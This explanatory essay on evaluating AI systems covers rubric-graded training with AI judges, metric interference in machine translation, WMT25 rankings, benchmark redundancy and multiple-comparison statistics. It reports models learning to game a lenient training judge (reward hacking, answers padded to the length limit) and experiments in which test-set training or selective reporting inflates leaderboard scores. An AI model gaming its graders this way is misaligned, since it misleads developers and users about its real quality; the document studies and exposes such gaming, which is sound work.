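Many developers now train systems with rubrics, lists of criteria that an AI judge checks one by one. If one judge applies all twenty criteria in a rubric, its leniency affects every score, so the criteria don't work as twenty independent metrics. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the models on separate benchmarks and graded the answers with both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much.

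In the medical test of the largest model (8 billion parameters), the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, and the gap between the two widened from 29 to 44 points. In the science test, the stronger judge's score fell from about 68% to 46%. By then every science answer ran to the length limit, as most answers did in Sahoo and Shenk's legal experiment. The training judge often passed criteria that the stronger judge failed, but the reverse happened in at most 3.1% of cases. Because the training judge's errors went almost entirely in one direction, adding criteria could not cancel them out.

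The remedy, Rubric Dropout, hides a random subset of a question's criteria at each training step and grades all 16 sampled answers on the rest. A trick that satisfies one criterion is then rewarded only some of the time. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Criteria hidden | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
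|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. With half the criteria hidden, the science score fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 22 without dropout. The peaks were similar, so a developer who stopped training at the right moment would have gained nearly as much without dropout, but identifying that moment requires the stronger judge. Hiding 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than hiding none. The medical differences are small and come from one run per setting, so the science results are stronger evidence.

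Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all measure clear organization and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, at least one remains 87.5% of the time, and the model can still gain from the same trick. Yang and colleagues tried Block Dropout, which groups criteria with similar wording and hides each group as a whole. It did better than ordinary dropout in both subjects and at all three model sizes, which is consistent with three near-copies acting as little more than one metric. Giving more weight to the criteria on which sampled answers differed most produced a late medical score of 27.0%, worse than leaving the rubric unchanged. Yang and colleagues suggest that this weighting put the most pressure on the criteria the model was learning to game.

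The stronger judge checks whether an answer meets the listed criteria. It cannot reveal the loss of a quality that the benchmark's rubrics omit.

### Tuning a translator on one metric and checking it with another

Machine translation offers a larger test because the field has many metrics, and researchers have long tuned systems on one and evaluated them with another. Older, lexical metrics such as BLEU and chrF count the words or character sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation. Neural metrics such as COMET, BLEURT and MetricX are models trained to predict human ratings.

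Developers often use a metric to choose among a system's own translations, a method called minimum Bayes risk decoding. The system generates a pool of candidates, say 20, and the metric scores each one against every other candidate as if that other candidate were the reference. The system outputs the candidate with the highest average score. Because the pool is sampled from the system's probability distribution over translations, this average estimates the score the candidate would get against an unknown correct translation. Human raters generally prefer translations chosen this way to those from ordinary decoding, but the method also favours translations that the metric overrates.

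In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) define metric interference as the use of the same or related metrics for both tuning and evaluation. They decoded with one metric at a time and scored the results with nine. These are seven of the nine rows for translation from English to Chinese. The baseline is "greedy" decoding, which takes the most likely next word at each step.

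| Evaluation metric | Greedy | Decoding with COMET | Decoding with BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 87.22 | 88.38 | 87.06 |
| BLEURT | 72.89 | 72.55 | 74.33 |
| CometKiwi | 81.23 | 81.95 | 81.65 |
| xCOMET, with reference | 87.27 | 87.95 | 87.61 |
| MetricX, with reference (lower is better) | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| chrF | 43.23 | 39.75 | 38.91 |
| BLEU | 44.46 | 40.21 | 39.14 |

Decoding with COMET improved six of the nine metrics, which included every neural metric except BLEURT, and worsened the two lexical metrics, BLEU and chrF. The six gains are weaker evidence of better translation than they appear, because those metrics have similar training data and designs. The drops in BLEU and chrF are also inconclusive, since both metrics penalize good translations that use different words from the reference.

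Pombal and colleagues compared individual translations to separate real gains from inflated scores. When they replaced the 7-billion-parameter translator with a 70-billion-parameter one, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of translations. When they kept the smaller translator and decoded with COMET, about a third of translations improved on COMET but got worse on chrF. Translations whose chrF score did not change still gained almost 2 COMET points on average. Decoding with BLEURT also inflated COMET relative to chrF, though less, even though COMET was not used to choose the translations. BLEURT and COMET scores for individual translations have a correlation of 0.75.

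Human ratings showed the same distortion in COMET when COMET had chosen the translations. The evidence that related metrics were inflated is less direct because it comes from comparing them with chrF. AI judges showed a similar pattern in Chinese-to-English translation. Decoding with a judge called Prometheus raised the Prometheus score from 3.54 to 4.06 and slightly improved a second AI judge's score, but the COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

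Interference was milder when a metric was used only to select training data. Pombal and colleagues trained models on 80,000 examples selected from 10 million using different metrics. Each model did best on the metric used to select its data or on close relatives of that metric, but according to most metrics, all of the models improved on random selection. The metrics were therefore fairly safe for comparing these models with the baseline, but not with each other.

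### The WMT25 rankings

WMT, an annual translation competition, compared a combined automatic ranking with human judgement in 2025. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, August 2025) ranked the entrants with a score called AutoRank. For most languages, this was an equally weighted average of five metrics: xCOMET, MetricX, CometKiwi and two AI judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, which both used the GEMBA prompt. The organizers warned that some entrants had optimized for these same metrics, which can inflate scores, citing *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs and colleagues, 2024). They combined different kinds of metric to limit this problem, but noted that learned metrics correlate strongly and that entrants might have optimized for the AI judges too.

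*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, November 2025) reported human evaluations for 16 language pairs. For 14 of them, annotators marked the errors in each passage and then scored it from 0 to 100. Shy-hunyuan-MT had come first in the automatic ranking for 15 of the 16 pairs. In the human evaluation, it was statistically tied for first in only two, Italian and Korean, though it was still the best small open model for ten pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, finished in the top group for 14 pairs.

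The table lists some of the largest changes in rank for language pairs where AutoRank used several metrics. Human ranks are ranges because of statistical ties, and they include the human translation as a competitor.

| Language pair | System | Automatic rank | Human rank | Reported use of metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Egyptian Arabic | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | 11–16 | Reward in training |
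| English–Egyptian Arabic | Wenyiil | 2 | 15–18 | Re-ranking |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | Command A | 15 | 3 | None |
| English–Japanese | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | 8–12 | Reward in training |
| English–Japanese | In2x | 2 | 9–16 | Re-ranking |
| English–Japanese | KIKIS | 6 | 13–16 | None |
| English–Chinese | Algharb | 4 | 1 | Re-ranking |
| English–Chinese | Claude 4 | 12 | 2–5 | None |

Most of the systems that fell furthest had used metrics to choose among candidate translations (re-ranking) or as a training reward. However, KIKIS fell although its developers reported neither, and Algharb rose to first place in Chinese although it used re-ranking. Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers reported no re-ranking, but they had trained it using a larger version of xCOMET and the GEMBA prompt running on DeepSeek V3 as rewards. These rewards were closely related to three of the five metrics in AutoRank, which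 Kocmi and colleagues say may explain the system's fall.

Command A entered both as a general-purpose model and as CommandA-WMT, which its developers had tuned for translation and combined with minimum Bayes risk decoding. The tuned version scored higher on AutoRank in all eight language pairs where human raters judged both versions. Human raters also scored it higher in six, so much of the improvement was real. But its human scores were slightly lower for Czech–German, at 85.6 compared with 86.8, and far lower for Egyptian Arabic, at 34.6 compared with 74.0. The tuning also involved new training data, so optimization against metrics may not explain all of these differences.

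Five metrics failed together on Egyptian Arabic. The four systems that AutoRank placed highest received human scores below 4 out of 100, while GPT-4.1 received 77. Kocmi and colleagues report that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, when asked for Egyptian Arabic. A metric with no information about the requested variety is likely to miss this error. The human scores do not look like noise, since the three annotators' ratings had a correlation of 0.96 on the passages they all rated.

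One of the five metrics was GEMBA with GPT-4.1 as the judge, using a prompt that names the target language. Its five highest-scoring systems for Egyptian Arabic were the same five machine systems that human raters placed highest, but averaging it with the other metrics hid this. Even GPT-4.1 gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 75 out of 100, while human raters gave it 3.2. GPT-4.1 was also judging its own translations, and nobody could have known before the human evaluation that it was the metric to trust.

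Disagreement among the metrics did not protect against overoptimization either. For each paragraph, Kocmi and colleagues ranked the systems by each metric and divided them into ten equal groups. In 24% of cases, two metrics placed the same translation at least six groups apart. The metrics had many separate errors that averaging could reduce, but they also shared enough errors to rank the wrong systems highest.

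### What a held-out metric needs

A held-out metric has to make different errors from the metrics used for optimization. Suppose a developer selects outputs with metric A and checks them with metric B. If the two errors are jointly normal and independent of quality, then

average overstatement by B = r × (σ_B/σ_A) × average overstatement by A

where r is the correlation between the errors and the σs are their standard deviations. With equally large errors and r = 0.5, the check repeats half of the inflation. Testing more outputs doesn't remove this bias, because selection pushes B's errors in the same direction every time. If r = 0, the bias disappears and only random noise remains, which a larger test does average out. An independent metric can therefore be fairly noisy and still be a better check than a precise relative of the metric used in training.

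To catch overoptimization, a metric must be independent of the metrics being optimized and must respond to the quality in question. Lexical metrics are less closely related to COMET than BLEURT is, but they correlate poorly with human judgement. A check for Egyptian Arabic has to distinguish it from formal Arabic. For GSM8K, the answer key meets both requirements, which is why it exposed a failure that four evaluators had missed.

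Human ratings come closest to measuring quality in open-ended work, but raters also make errors. On shared control passages, agreement between WMT25 annotators was only 0.23 for English–Chinese and 0.28 for English–Japanese. Some Serbian translations used the Latin alphabet where the task required Cyrillic, and annotators' scores for this same fault ranged from 10 to 90 points. Neural translation metrics are also trained on human ratings, so they can miss the kinds of errors that raters habitually overlook.

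The metric also has to stay out of every stage of development, because using it to filter data, re-rank outputs or choose a checkpoint selects for its errors, just as training on it does. Using Yang and colleagues' stronger judge to decide when to stop training, for example, would make its score at that point slightly too favourable. An unbiased score would have to come from another metric or from fresh questions.

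When no independent measure is available, evaluators can partly make up for it by using the relationships between metrics. Pombal and colleagues train a model to predict the interfering metric's score from several other metrics, using translations by systems that were not tuned on it. For a tuned system, they then replace the inflated score with the predicted one. On data from the 2024 competition, this method ranked systems and translations more accurately than leading metrics did for most language pairs, and it beat that year's version of AutoRank. But evaluators can apply the correction only if they know which metrics were used to develop the system. WMT25 asked entrants to describe their methods, but three of the listed systems came with no information.

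## How much separate information does a large benchmark suite contain?

The WMT25 organizers averaged five metrics, and one kind of mistake distorted most of them. Large benchmark suites combine dozens or hundreds of tests, so any one flaw should be less likely to decide the result. But fifty tests that rank models in the same order provide little more information than one of them, and developers who pick their own tests from a suite can easily report results selectively.

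### A fixed grid for every model

Most early suites for language models were collections of datasets, each with a single metric, usually accuracy. BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of more than 200 tasks, followed this pattern. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) introduced HELM, a suite designed as a grid of 16 core scenarios and seven categories of metric. A scenario is a task in a particular domain and language, such as summarizing English news articles. The metrics covered accuracy, calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Liang and colleagues measured 98 of the grid's 112 cells and listed what the grid left out, such as languages other than English.

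Before HELM, the average model had public results on only 17.9% of the core scenarios, even counting results that other researchers published later. The original papers on two prominent models, Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model, had no datasets in common. For HELM, Liang and colleagues tested 30 models from 12 organizations and raised the average to 96.0%. They gave every model the same prompts, which mattered because changing the prompt could move one model's accuracy on one scenario from 30% to 80%.

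Testing every model on the same set of benchmarks limits selective reporting. When developers choose their own benchmarks, readers cannot tell whether a missing score means that the developer never ran the test or left out a poor result. In HELM, outsiders ran every model on the same scenarios, so developers could not leave out weak results, and a missing score would stand out against the other models' complete results. Using more benchmarks does not by itself limit selective reporting. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) collected the scores that developers had published for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, about nine times the number of core scenarios in HELM. Developers had reported only 10.3% of the possible scores.

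Some room for selection remains. The designers of a grid decide what goes into it, and a developer can still advertise only its best cells, although readers can look up the others. A public grid also tells developers exactly what to train for. And somebody has to keep it going: HELM entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to its documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. (CRFM is the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models.)

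Some of HELM's seven metrics overlap. Liang and colleagues found that accuracy, robustness and fairness are strongly correlated, partly because HELM measures robustness and fairness as worst-case accuracy after changes to the input, such as typos or a different dialect. Even so, the robustness metric revealed a serious failure. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA had the third-highest accuracy, at 72.6%, but fell to 38.9% after such small changes to the input.

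### Counting dimensions

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, estimate how much independent information a suite contains with a quantity they call effective dimensionality. The calculation starts from a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the models differ, beginning with the one that accounts for the most variance. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along these directions, then

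effective dimensionality = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The formula comes from physics, where its name is the participation ratio. It gives 1 when all the variation lies along one direction, and k when k directions share the variation equally. Here are three cases for a suite of three benchmarks whose scores all have variance 1:

| Relationship between the benchmarks | Variances along the three directions | Effective dimensionality |
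|---|---|---|
| All uncorrelated | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| Two identical, one unrelated | 2, 1, 0 | 1.8 |
| All identical | 3, 0, 0 | 1 |

When the benchmarks have equal variance, the formula simplifies to k/(1 + (k − 1)q), where k is the number of benchmarks and q is the average squared correlation between pairs. This resembles the formula for the effective number of metrics, but it uses correlations between scores, which can be high even when the errors are independent. A low effective dimensionality therefore shows that the benchmarks rank existing models similarly, but does not show whether the same trick would raise all their scores.

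Sha and Zhao applied the measure to Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard v2, which reported six benchmark scores per model. Across 4,576 models, the six scores had an effective dimensionality of about 1.7. The models ranked almost identically on BBH, a set of hard tasks from BIG-bench, and MMLU-Pro, which has questions in 14 subject areas, with a correlation of 0.96. Dropping MMLU-Pro changed the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02, while dropping IFEval, a test of following instructions, changed it by 0.30.

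The formula squares the correlations, so it ignores their sign. In a subset of 188 models, scores on MATH (mathematics problems) and MuSR (a reasoning test) had a correlation of −0.64, meaning that models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other. The formula counts this as the same overlap as a correlation of +0.64, although someone choosing among those models would need to see both scores.

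Sha and Zhao warn that the result also depends on the level at which evaluators aggregate the scores. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models can call software functions correctly, has 20 categories. The second-largest component accounts for 26% of the variance in the category averages but only 5% in the results on individual questions, so the averages make the benchmark look broader than it is. Averaging has the opposite effect on MMLU-Pro, which has an effective dimensionality of 1.1 based on subject averages and 6.8 based on individual questions.

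Results on single questions contain a lot of noise, which can look like extra dimensions. BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, had an effective dimensionality of 29, one of the highest figures Sha and Zhao give for a single benchmark. Only eight or nine of its dimensions were larger than randomly shuffled data would produce, and only two or three were reliably reproducible. Sha and Zhao therefore treat effective dimensionality as an upper bound, useful for spotting redundancy but not for counting abilities. The leaderboard's effective dimensionality is 1.7 when calculated from its six overall scores, and 4.5 when calculated from 43 subtask scores for a smaller set of 188 models.

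Effective dimensionality also depends on which models are compared. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026) found that 12 benchmarks had an effective dimensionality of 2.1 across 295 models but 4.8 among the better half. Large models beat small ones at almost everything, so when a comparison includes both, a single dimension accounts for most of the variation in scores. Among strong models, that dimension matters less and their particular strengths become visible. However, noise also makes up a larger share of the remaining differences, so some of the increase may not reflect real abilities. Wang's most varied collection, 31 benchmarks on subjects from coding to writing, had an effective dimensionality of 7.1 across 49 leading models.

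Specialized suites can be just as redundant. *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) studied 51 models on 12 benchmarks of the spatial and visual skills that robots need. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.487. One component explained 55.2% of the variance, so the effective dimensionality cannot exceed about 3.1. This component had a correlation of 0.95 with the models' general ability, as measured by nine benchmarks unrelated to robotics. Removing the effect of general ability lowered the average correlation between benchmarks to 0.250. General ability thus accounted for about half of what the benchmarks had in common, and benchmarks meant to measure safety can have the same problem. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of 23 cybersecurity tasks, a single component explained 95% of the variance,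 though across only ten models.

Navasardyan and Davtyan also looked for a smaller suite. They scored each benchmark by how widely it separates models, multiplied by the share of its variance that the benchmarks already chosen could not predict. By this measure, four of the 12 benchmarks kept 78.5% of the suite's total value. However, a noisy benchmark is hard to predict from the others, so noise can look like unique information, a weakness they acknowledge in part.

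### Do the extra benchmarks still help?

Redundant benchmarks can still be useful. Several measurements of one ability have less noise than a single measurement, and a test that is too easy for the best models may separate weaker ones that all fail a harder test. To see whether this matters in practice, Lin and Lin first set aside whole families of related benchmarks. They then ranked models twice, once using ten benchmarks from an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and once using their full pool. Finally, they checked how well each ranking predicted the order of the models on the benchmarks they had set aside.

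The larger pool predicted the held-out benchmarks better than the curated ten did. Among models with at least three scores on the curated ten, the average rank correlation with the held-out benchmarks rose from 0.804 to 0.839, a gain of 0.035 (95% interval 0.018 to 0.052). The gain was 0.036 when Lin and Lin included every model with at least one such score. They repeated the comparison on BIG-bench with 30 model configurations, where using the full set of tasks instead of ten raised the correlation from 0.17 to 0.25, a larger gain but from a much lower starting point.

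The gain depended on how Lin and Lin combined the scores. They fitted a curve for each benchmark relating a model's ability to its expected score, so that a high score on an easy test counted for less than a high score on a hard one. When they averaged standardized scores instead, the larger pool improved the correlation by 0.008 in the stricter comparison, too little to distinguish from zero.

Making the scores comparable helped about as much as adding more of them. Developers often run the same benchmark under different settings, and 38 of the benchmarks had differences that Lin and Lin could not resolve. They compared the pools with and without these benchmarks, using the same models and the same 66 held-out benchmarks:

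| Benchmarks used to rank the models | All settings | Unresolved differences removed |
|---|---|---|
| Curated suite | 0.743 | 0.791 |
| Full pool | 0.794 | 0.815 |

Cleaning up the curated suite shrank the predictive advantage of the full pool, which still had its inconsistencies, to only 0.024. That difference was not statistically significant after Lin and Lin corrected for multiple comparisons. This supports HELM's decision to run every model under the same conditions. The experiment, however, measures success by other benchmark scores that developers chose to publish, so it cannot show that a larger pool better predicts how well a model serves its users.

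### Duplicates gain weight

In a simple average, every benchmark counts equally, so an ability that three benchmarks measure counts three times. Navasardyan and Davtyan cite Google's report on Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which gave results on four benchmarks that test pointing to a place or object in an image. Their own suite contained two pairs of near-duplicates, one of them a pair of pointing tests. When they merged each pair into one column and recalculated the averages, 22 of the 51 models moved at least three places in the ranking. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 dropped eight places, while GPT-4o, which was relatively weak at pointing, rose nine.

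Lin and Lin measured the effect with exact copies, which add weight but no information. For each of eight benchmarks in turn, they added four copies and ranked all 354 configurations again. With equal weights, the configurations moved by an average of 1.95 places. Lin and Lin then gave less weight to benchmarks whose written descriptions resembled many others, so that an isolated benchmark and its four copies would each get a fifth of the original weight. This reduced the average movement to 0.63 places, though the largest shift was still 44 places. The reweighting did not measurably improve the prediction of held-out benchmarks, but it limits how far anyone can raise a model's rank by listing its best result several times.

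Incomplete reporting can reverse the advantage of reweighting. When only a quarter of the models with a score on the original benchmark also had scores on the copies, models moved an average of 0.76 places with reweighting and 0.68 without it. Because of the copies, reweighting reduced the original's weight to a fifth for every model, including those with no scores on the copies to make up the difference. Lin and Lin cut the movement to 0.15 places by calculating the weights separately for each model from the benchmarks it had results for.

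### Diversity makes rankings less stable

Choosing benchmarks that disagree makes a suite less redundant, but Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, found that it also makes the overall ranking less stable. They defined a suite's diversity as the extent to which its tasks disagree about the order of the models, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for random ones. They then looked for changes that should not matter, because they preserve the order of the models on every task, and measured how much the overall ranking changed.

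For seven suites that average scores, Zhang and Hardt replaced some of the correct answers in each task with random ones. In expectation, this narrows the gaps between models on that task without changing their order, and so gives the task less weight in the average. They then searched for the most disruptive combination of these changes. In an earlier version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had a diversity of 0.82, they could reverse the order of 54% of model pairs. In GLUE and SuperGLUE, two older suites with diversities of 0.16 and 0.13, they could reverse only 11% and 12%. The correlation between diversity and instability was 0.96.

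Eleven other suites, including parts of HELM, ranked models by how often each beat the others. For these, the change was adding weaker models, and the correlation was 0.61. Zhang and Hardt show how an added model can change the ranking, using an example with three models and nine tasks. Models A and B each win 10 head-to-head comparisons. A fourth model is then added that loses to B on all nine tasks but beats A on three. B now leads A by 19 wins to 16, although their order on every task is unchanged. This is an instance of Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting. It implies that no method of combining rankings can always avoid such effects, unless it lets one task decide the whole ranking or sometimes ignores agreement among all the tasks.

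The trade-off for averaged scores follows largely from the definitions, because removing tasks changes the ranking exactly when the tasks disagree. Zhang and Hardt let themselves randomize almost all the answers in a task, which comes close to removing it. When they had to keep at least half of the answers intact, they could reverse only 13% of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The instability therefore comes less from the diversity of the tests than from combining them into one ranking.

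For selective reporting, this means that whoever sets the weights has more influence over how models rank on a diverse suite, though the influence can be considerable even on a redundant one. Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard v2. The model in first place changed in 38% of the draws, and 23 different models came first at least once. Dropping MMLU-Pro, which added almost no separate dimension, moved the leader to fourth. The same model ranked 441st on MATH. If evaluators publish the separate scores as well as the average, readers can at least see how much a ranking depends on the weights.

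### Small models trained on the test questions

The correlations so far describe models as developers ordinarily build them. Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, instead built models to beat the tests. They trained small models directly on the public test questions and answers from HELM Lite, a ten-scenario version of HELM. In the main experiment, they trained on nine scenarios and left out the tenth. The table shows some results for a model with 69 million parameters, far smaller than any leading language model.

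| Scenario | Best score on the leaderboard, May 2025 | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 80.9% | 88.5% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 86.3% | 86.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.6% | 98.0% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| WMT 2014 (translation, BLEU score) | 26.2 | 73.8 |
| OpenBookQA (left out of training) | 97.2% | 0.0% |

The small model beat the best leaderboard score on all nine scenarios it had trained on and scored zero on the tenth, which was held out. Its average over all ten was still 83.7, whereas an imaginary model that matched the best leaderboard score on every scenario would average only 76.7. The trick was obvious from the held-out score, but anyone who looked only at the average would have missed it, despite the variety of the ten scenarios.

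Hasan and colleagues set out to create a worst case, so their experiment is not evidence that developers train on test sets this blatantly. They did not test HELM's metrics for calibration, fairness, bias and toxicity, and it is unclear whether training on the test sets would inflate those scores as easily.

The number of tests a cheating developer would need to train on depends partly on how the suite combines its scores. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates this number for existing leaderboards, assuming that training on a task yields a perfect score there and changes nothing else. On HELM's version of MMLU, which has 57 subjects, the typical model would have to train on 28% of the subjects to reach first place if the leaderboard ranked models by average score, and on 78% if it ranked them by the average share of other models they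 beat. On BBH, the figures are 54% and 92%. Huge gains on a few tasks can raise an average a lot, but once a model has beaten every rival on a task, a higher score there earns it no more wins. HELM originally ranked models by wins, but HELM Capabilities, a 2025 version, used average scores, partly because a ranking by wins depends on which other models are in the comparison.

Redundant benchmarks can also help catch this kind of cheating. When Hasan and colleagues trained the 69-million-parameter model on MMLU alone, it scored about 90% on MMLU and below 3% on each of the other nine scenarios. If ordinary models that do well on one test also do well on another, a model that excels on only one of them should be investigated. Using two benchmarks as similar as BBH and MMLU-Pro adds little to a ranking but could provide a sensitive check, as long as the developer has not trained on both.

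## How does having many metrics make a favourable result more likely by chance?

A misleadingly good result can come from training on the test questions, as in Hasan and colleagues' experiment, or from luck. Every benchmark has a limited number of questions, so a model's score depends partly on which questions happen to be included. If a developer compares two equally good models on twenty benchmarks, one model will probably look clearly better on at least one of them.

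To decide what counts as "clearly better", researchers usually start from a null hypothesis, such as that two models are equally good. They then calculate a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as theirs if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, a result with a p-value below 0.05 is statistically significant. When there is no real difference, a test at this threshold still gives a significant result, called a false positive, 5% of the time.

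### How false positives accumulate

When there are no real effects, a test at the 5% significance level avoids a false positive with probability 0.95, and two independent tests both avoid one with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. The probability of at least one false positive in m independent tests, called the family-wise error rate, is therefore 1 − 0.95^m. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) gives this rate as 34% for eight tests and 64% for twenty. For a hundred tests it is 99.4%.

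If the tests look for both improvement and decline, these figures count false positives in either direction, and only half of those favour the developer. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, counts only false findings of benefit, at 2.5% per test, and gives a chance of about 22% of at least one among ten independent measures of a drug's effect. For twenty measures it would be 40%. The 64% figure applies to favourable results when each test looks only for improvement, with a 5% chance of a false positive.

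Correlation between the tests also lowers the family-wise error rate. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) notes that AI evaluations usually give every model the same questions, so the results of different comparisons are correlated. Similarly, if twenty metrics score the same answers, a lucky set of questions can raise all twenty. The table shows the effect for twenty tests for improvement only, assuming normally distributed errors and the same correlation between every pair of tests.

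| Correlation between tests | Chance of at least one false positive | Average number of false positives when there is at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 34% | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 7.3 |
| 1 | 5% | 20 |

Every row of the table averages one false positive per twenty tests. Correlation between metrics makes it less likely that any false positives occur, but those that do tend to occur together, so seven favourable results can look like seven separate confirmations when they all come from one lucky sample. Benchmarks with different questions, like BBH and MMLU-Pro, can have nearly independent chance errors even though they rank models almost identically.

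The number of tests also grows with the number of models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that comparing every pair among K models takes K(K − 1)/2 tests, or 45 tests for ten models on a single metric.

### Three ways to correct for the number of tests

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the family-wise error rate stays at or below 5% however the tests are correlated.

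Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, showed how to get the same guarantee with a less strict rule. The researcher sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. Suppose that ten of the null hypotheses are true. Until the procedure rejects one of them, at least ten hypotheses remain, so the limit is at most 0.05/10. A false positive therefore requires at least one of those ten p-values to fall below 0.05/10, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

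In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed instead to control the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant, which they called the false discovery rate. The share counts as zero if no results are declared significant. Their procedure ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and sets the limit for the p-value of rank i at 0.05 × i/m. The researcher finds the highest rank whose p-value is within its limit, and declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant.

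Benjamini and Hochberg's example is a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart-attack patients. It compared 15 outcomes after the start of treatment, and nine of the p-values were below 0.05. These are the five smallest, with the limit that each procedure sets:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 0.0067 |
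| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0033 | 0.0038 | 0.0100 |
| 4 (deaths) | 0.0095 | 0.0033 | 0.0042 | 0.0133 |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0033 | 0.0045 | 0.0167 |

Under both Bonferroni and Holm, only the first three results are significant, namely fewer allergic reactions and improvements on two measures of bleeding. Benjamini–Hochberg adds the fourth, a reduction in deaths, which the doctors who ran the trial had reported without any correction. Holm and Bonferroni agree here, but if the third p-value had been 0.0036, only Holm would have kept that result. In an example of Holm's with ten tests, two of them on effects of moderate size, Bonferroni detects both effects 44% of the time and Holm's procedure 57%.

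The answer also depends on which tests a researcher includes in the set. The heart-attack trial had 40 hypotheses, but Benjamini and Hochberg corrected for only the 15 in one group. Correcting for all 40 would lower the Bonferroni limit to 0.00125, and the result with a p-value of 0.0019, which was either the allergy result or one of the two bleeding results, would no longer be significant.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure has a further weakness when the person choosing the tests wants a particular result. Suppose a doubtful improvement has a p-value of 0.02 and the other nine tests in the set show nothing. The improvement fails because its p-value is above the limit of 0.005. If the developer adds twenty comparisons that the new model is certain to win, say against a much older model, the doubtful result ranks 21st of 30 and its limit rises to 0.035, so it passes. Under Bonferroni, the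 extra tests would have lowered the limit to 0.0017.

The choice of correction procedure can also decide the result in AI research. *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that go beyond what the user asked for, tests 36 correlations between benchmarks, using 16 models. Three of the six correlations between one of its measures and existing benchmarks were significant before correction. All three remained significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, but none did under the stricter Holm correction. The paper takes the lack of significant correlations under Holm as a sign that the measure captures something new, but a strict correction makes it easier to find no relationship, and 16 models are too few to rule one out.

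Corrections can also show that a ranking is less certain than it looks. *evalci* (2026) applied Holm's procedure to all 36 pairs among nine models on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. Three of the eight pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to separate, including two models a percentage point apart. The calculation used only overall scores, and comparing the models question by question might have separated some of these pairs.

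### When readers do not know how many tests there were

All three procedures need the number of tests, and Benjamini and Hochberg assume that researchers know the full set in advance. Suppose a developer runs twenty tests and publishes five, the best with a p-value of 0.008. A reader who corrects for five tests gets a Bonferroni limit of 0.01 and accepts the result, although the right limit for all twenty is 0.0025. As *evalci* points out, the correction has to include unreported comparisons.

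The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure fails completely if a developer publishes only results with p-values below 0.05. With k published results, the limit for the largest p-value is 0.05 × k/k, or 0.05, so every result passes. A reader could apply the procedure correctly to twenty published results and accept them all, even if all twenty were false positives.

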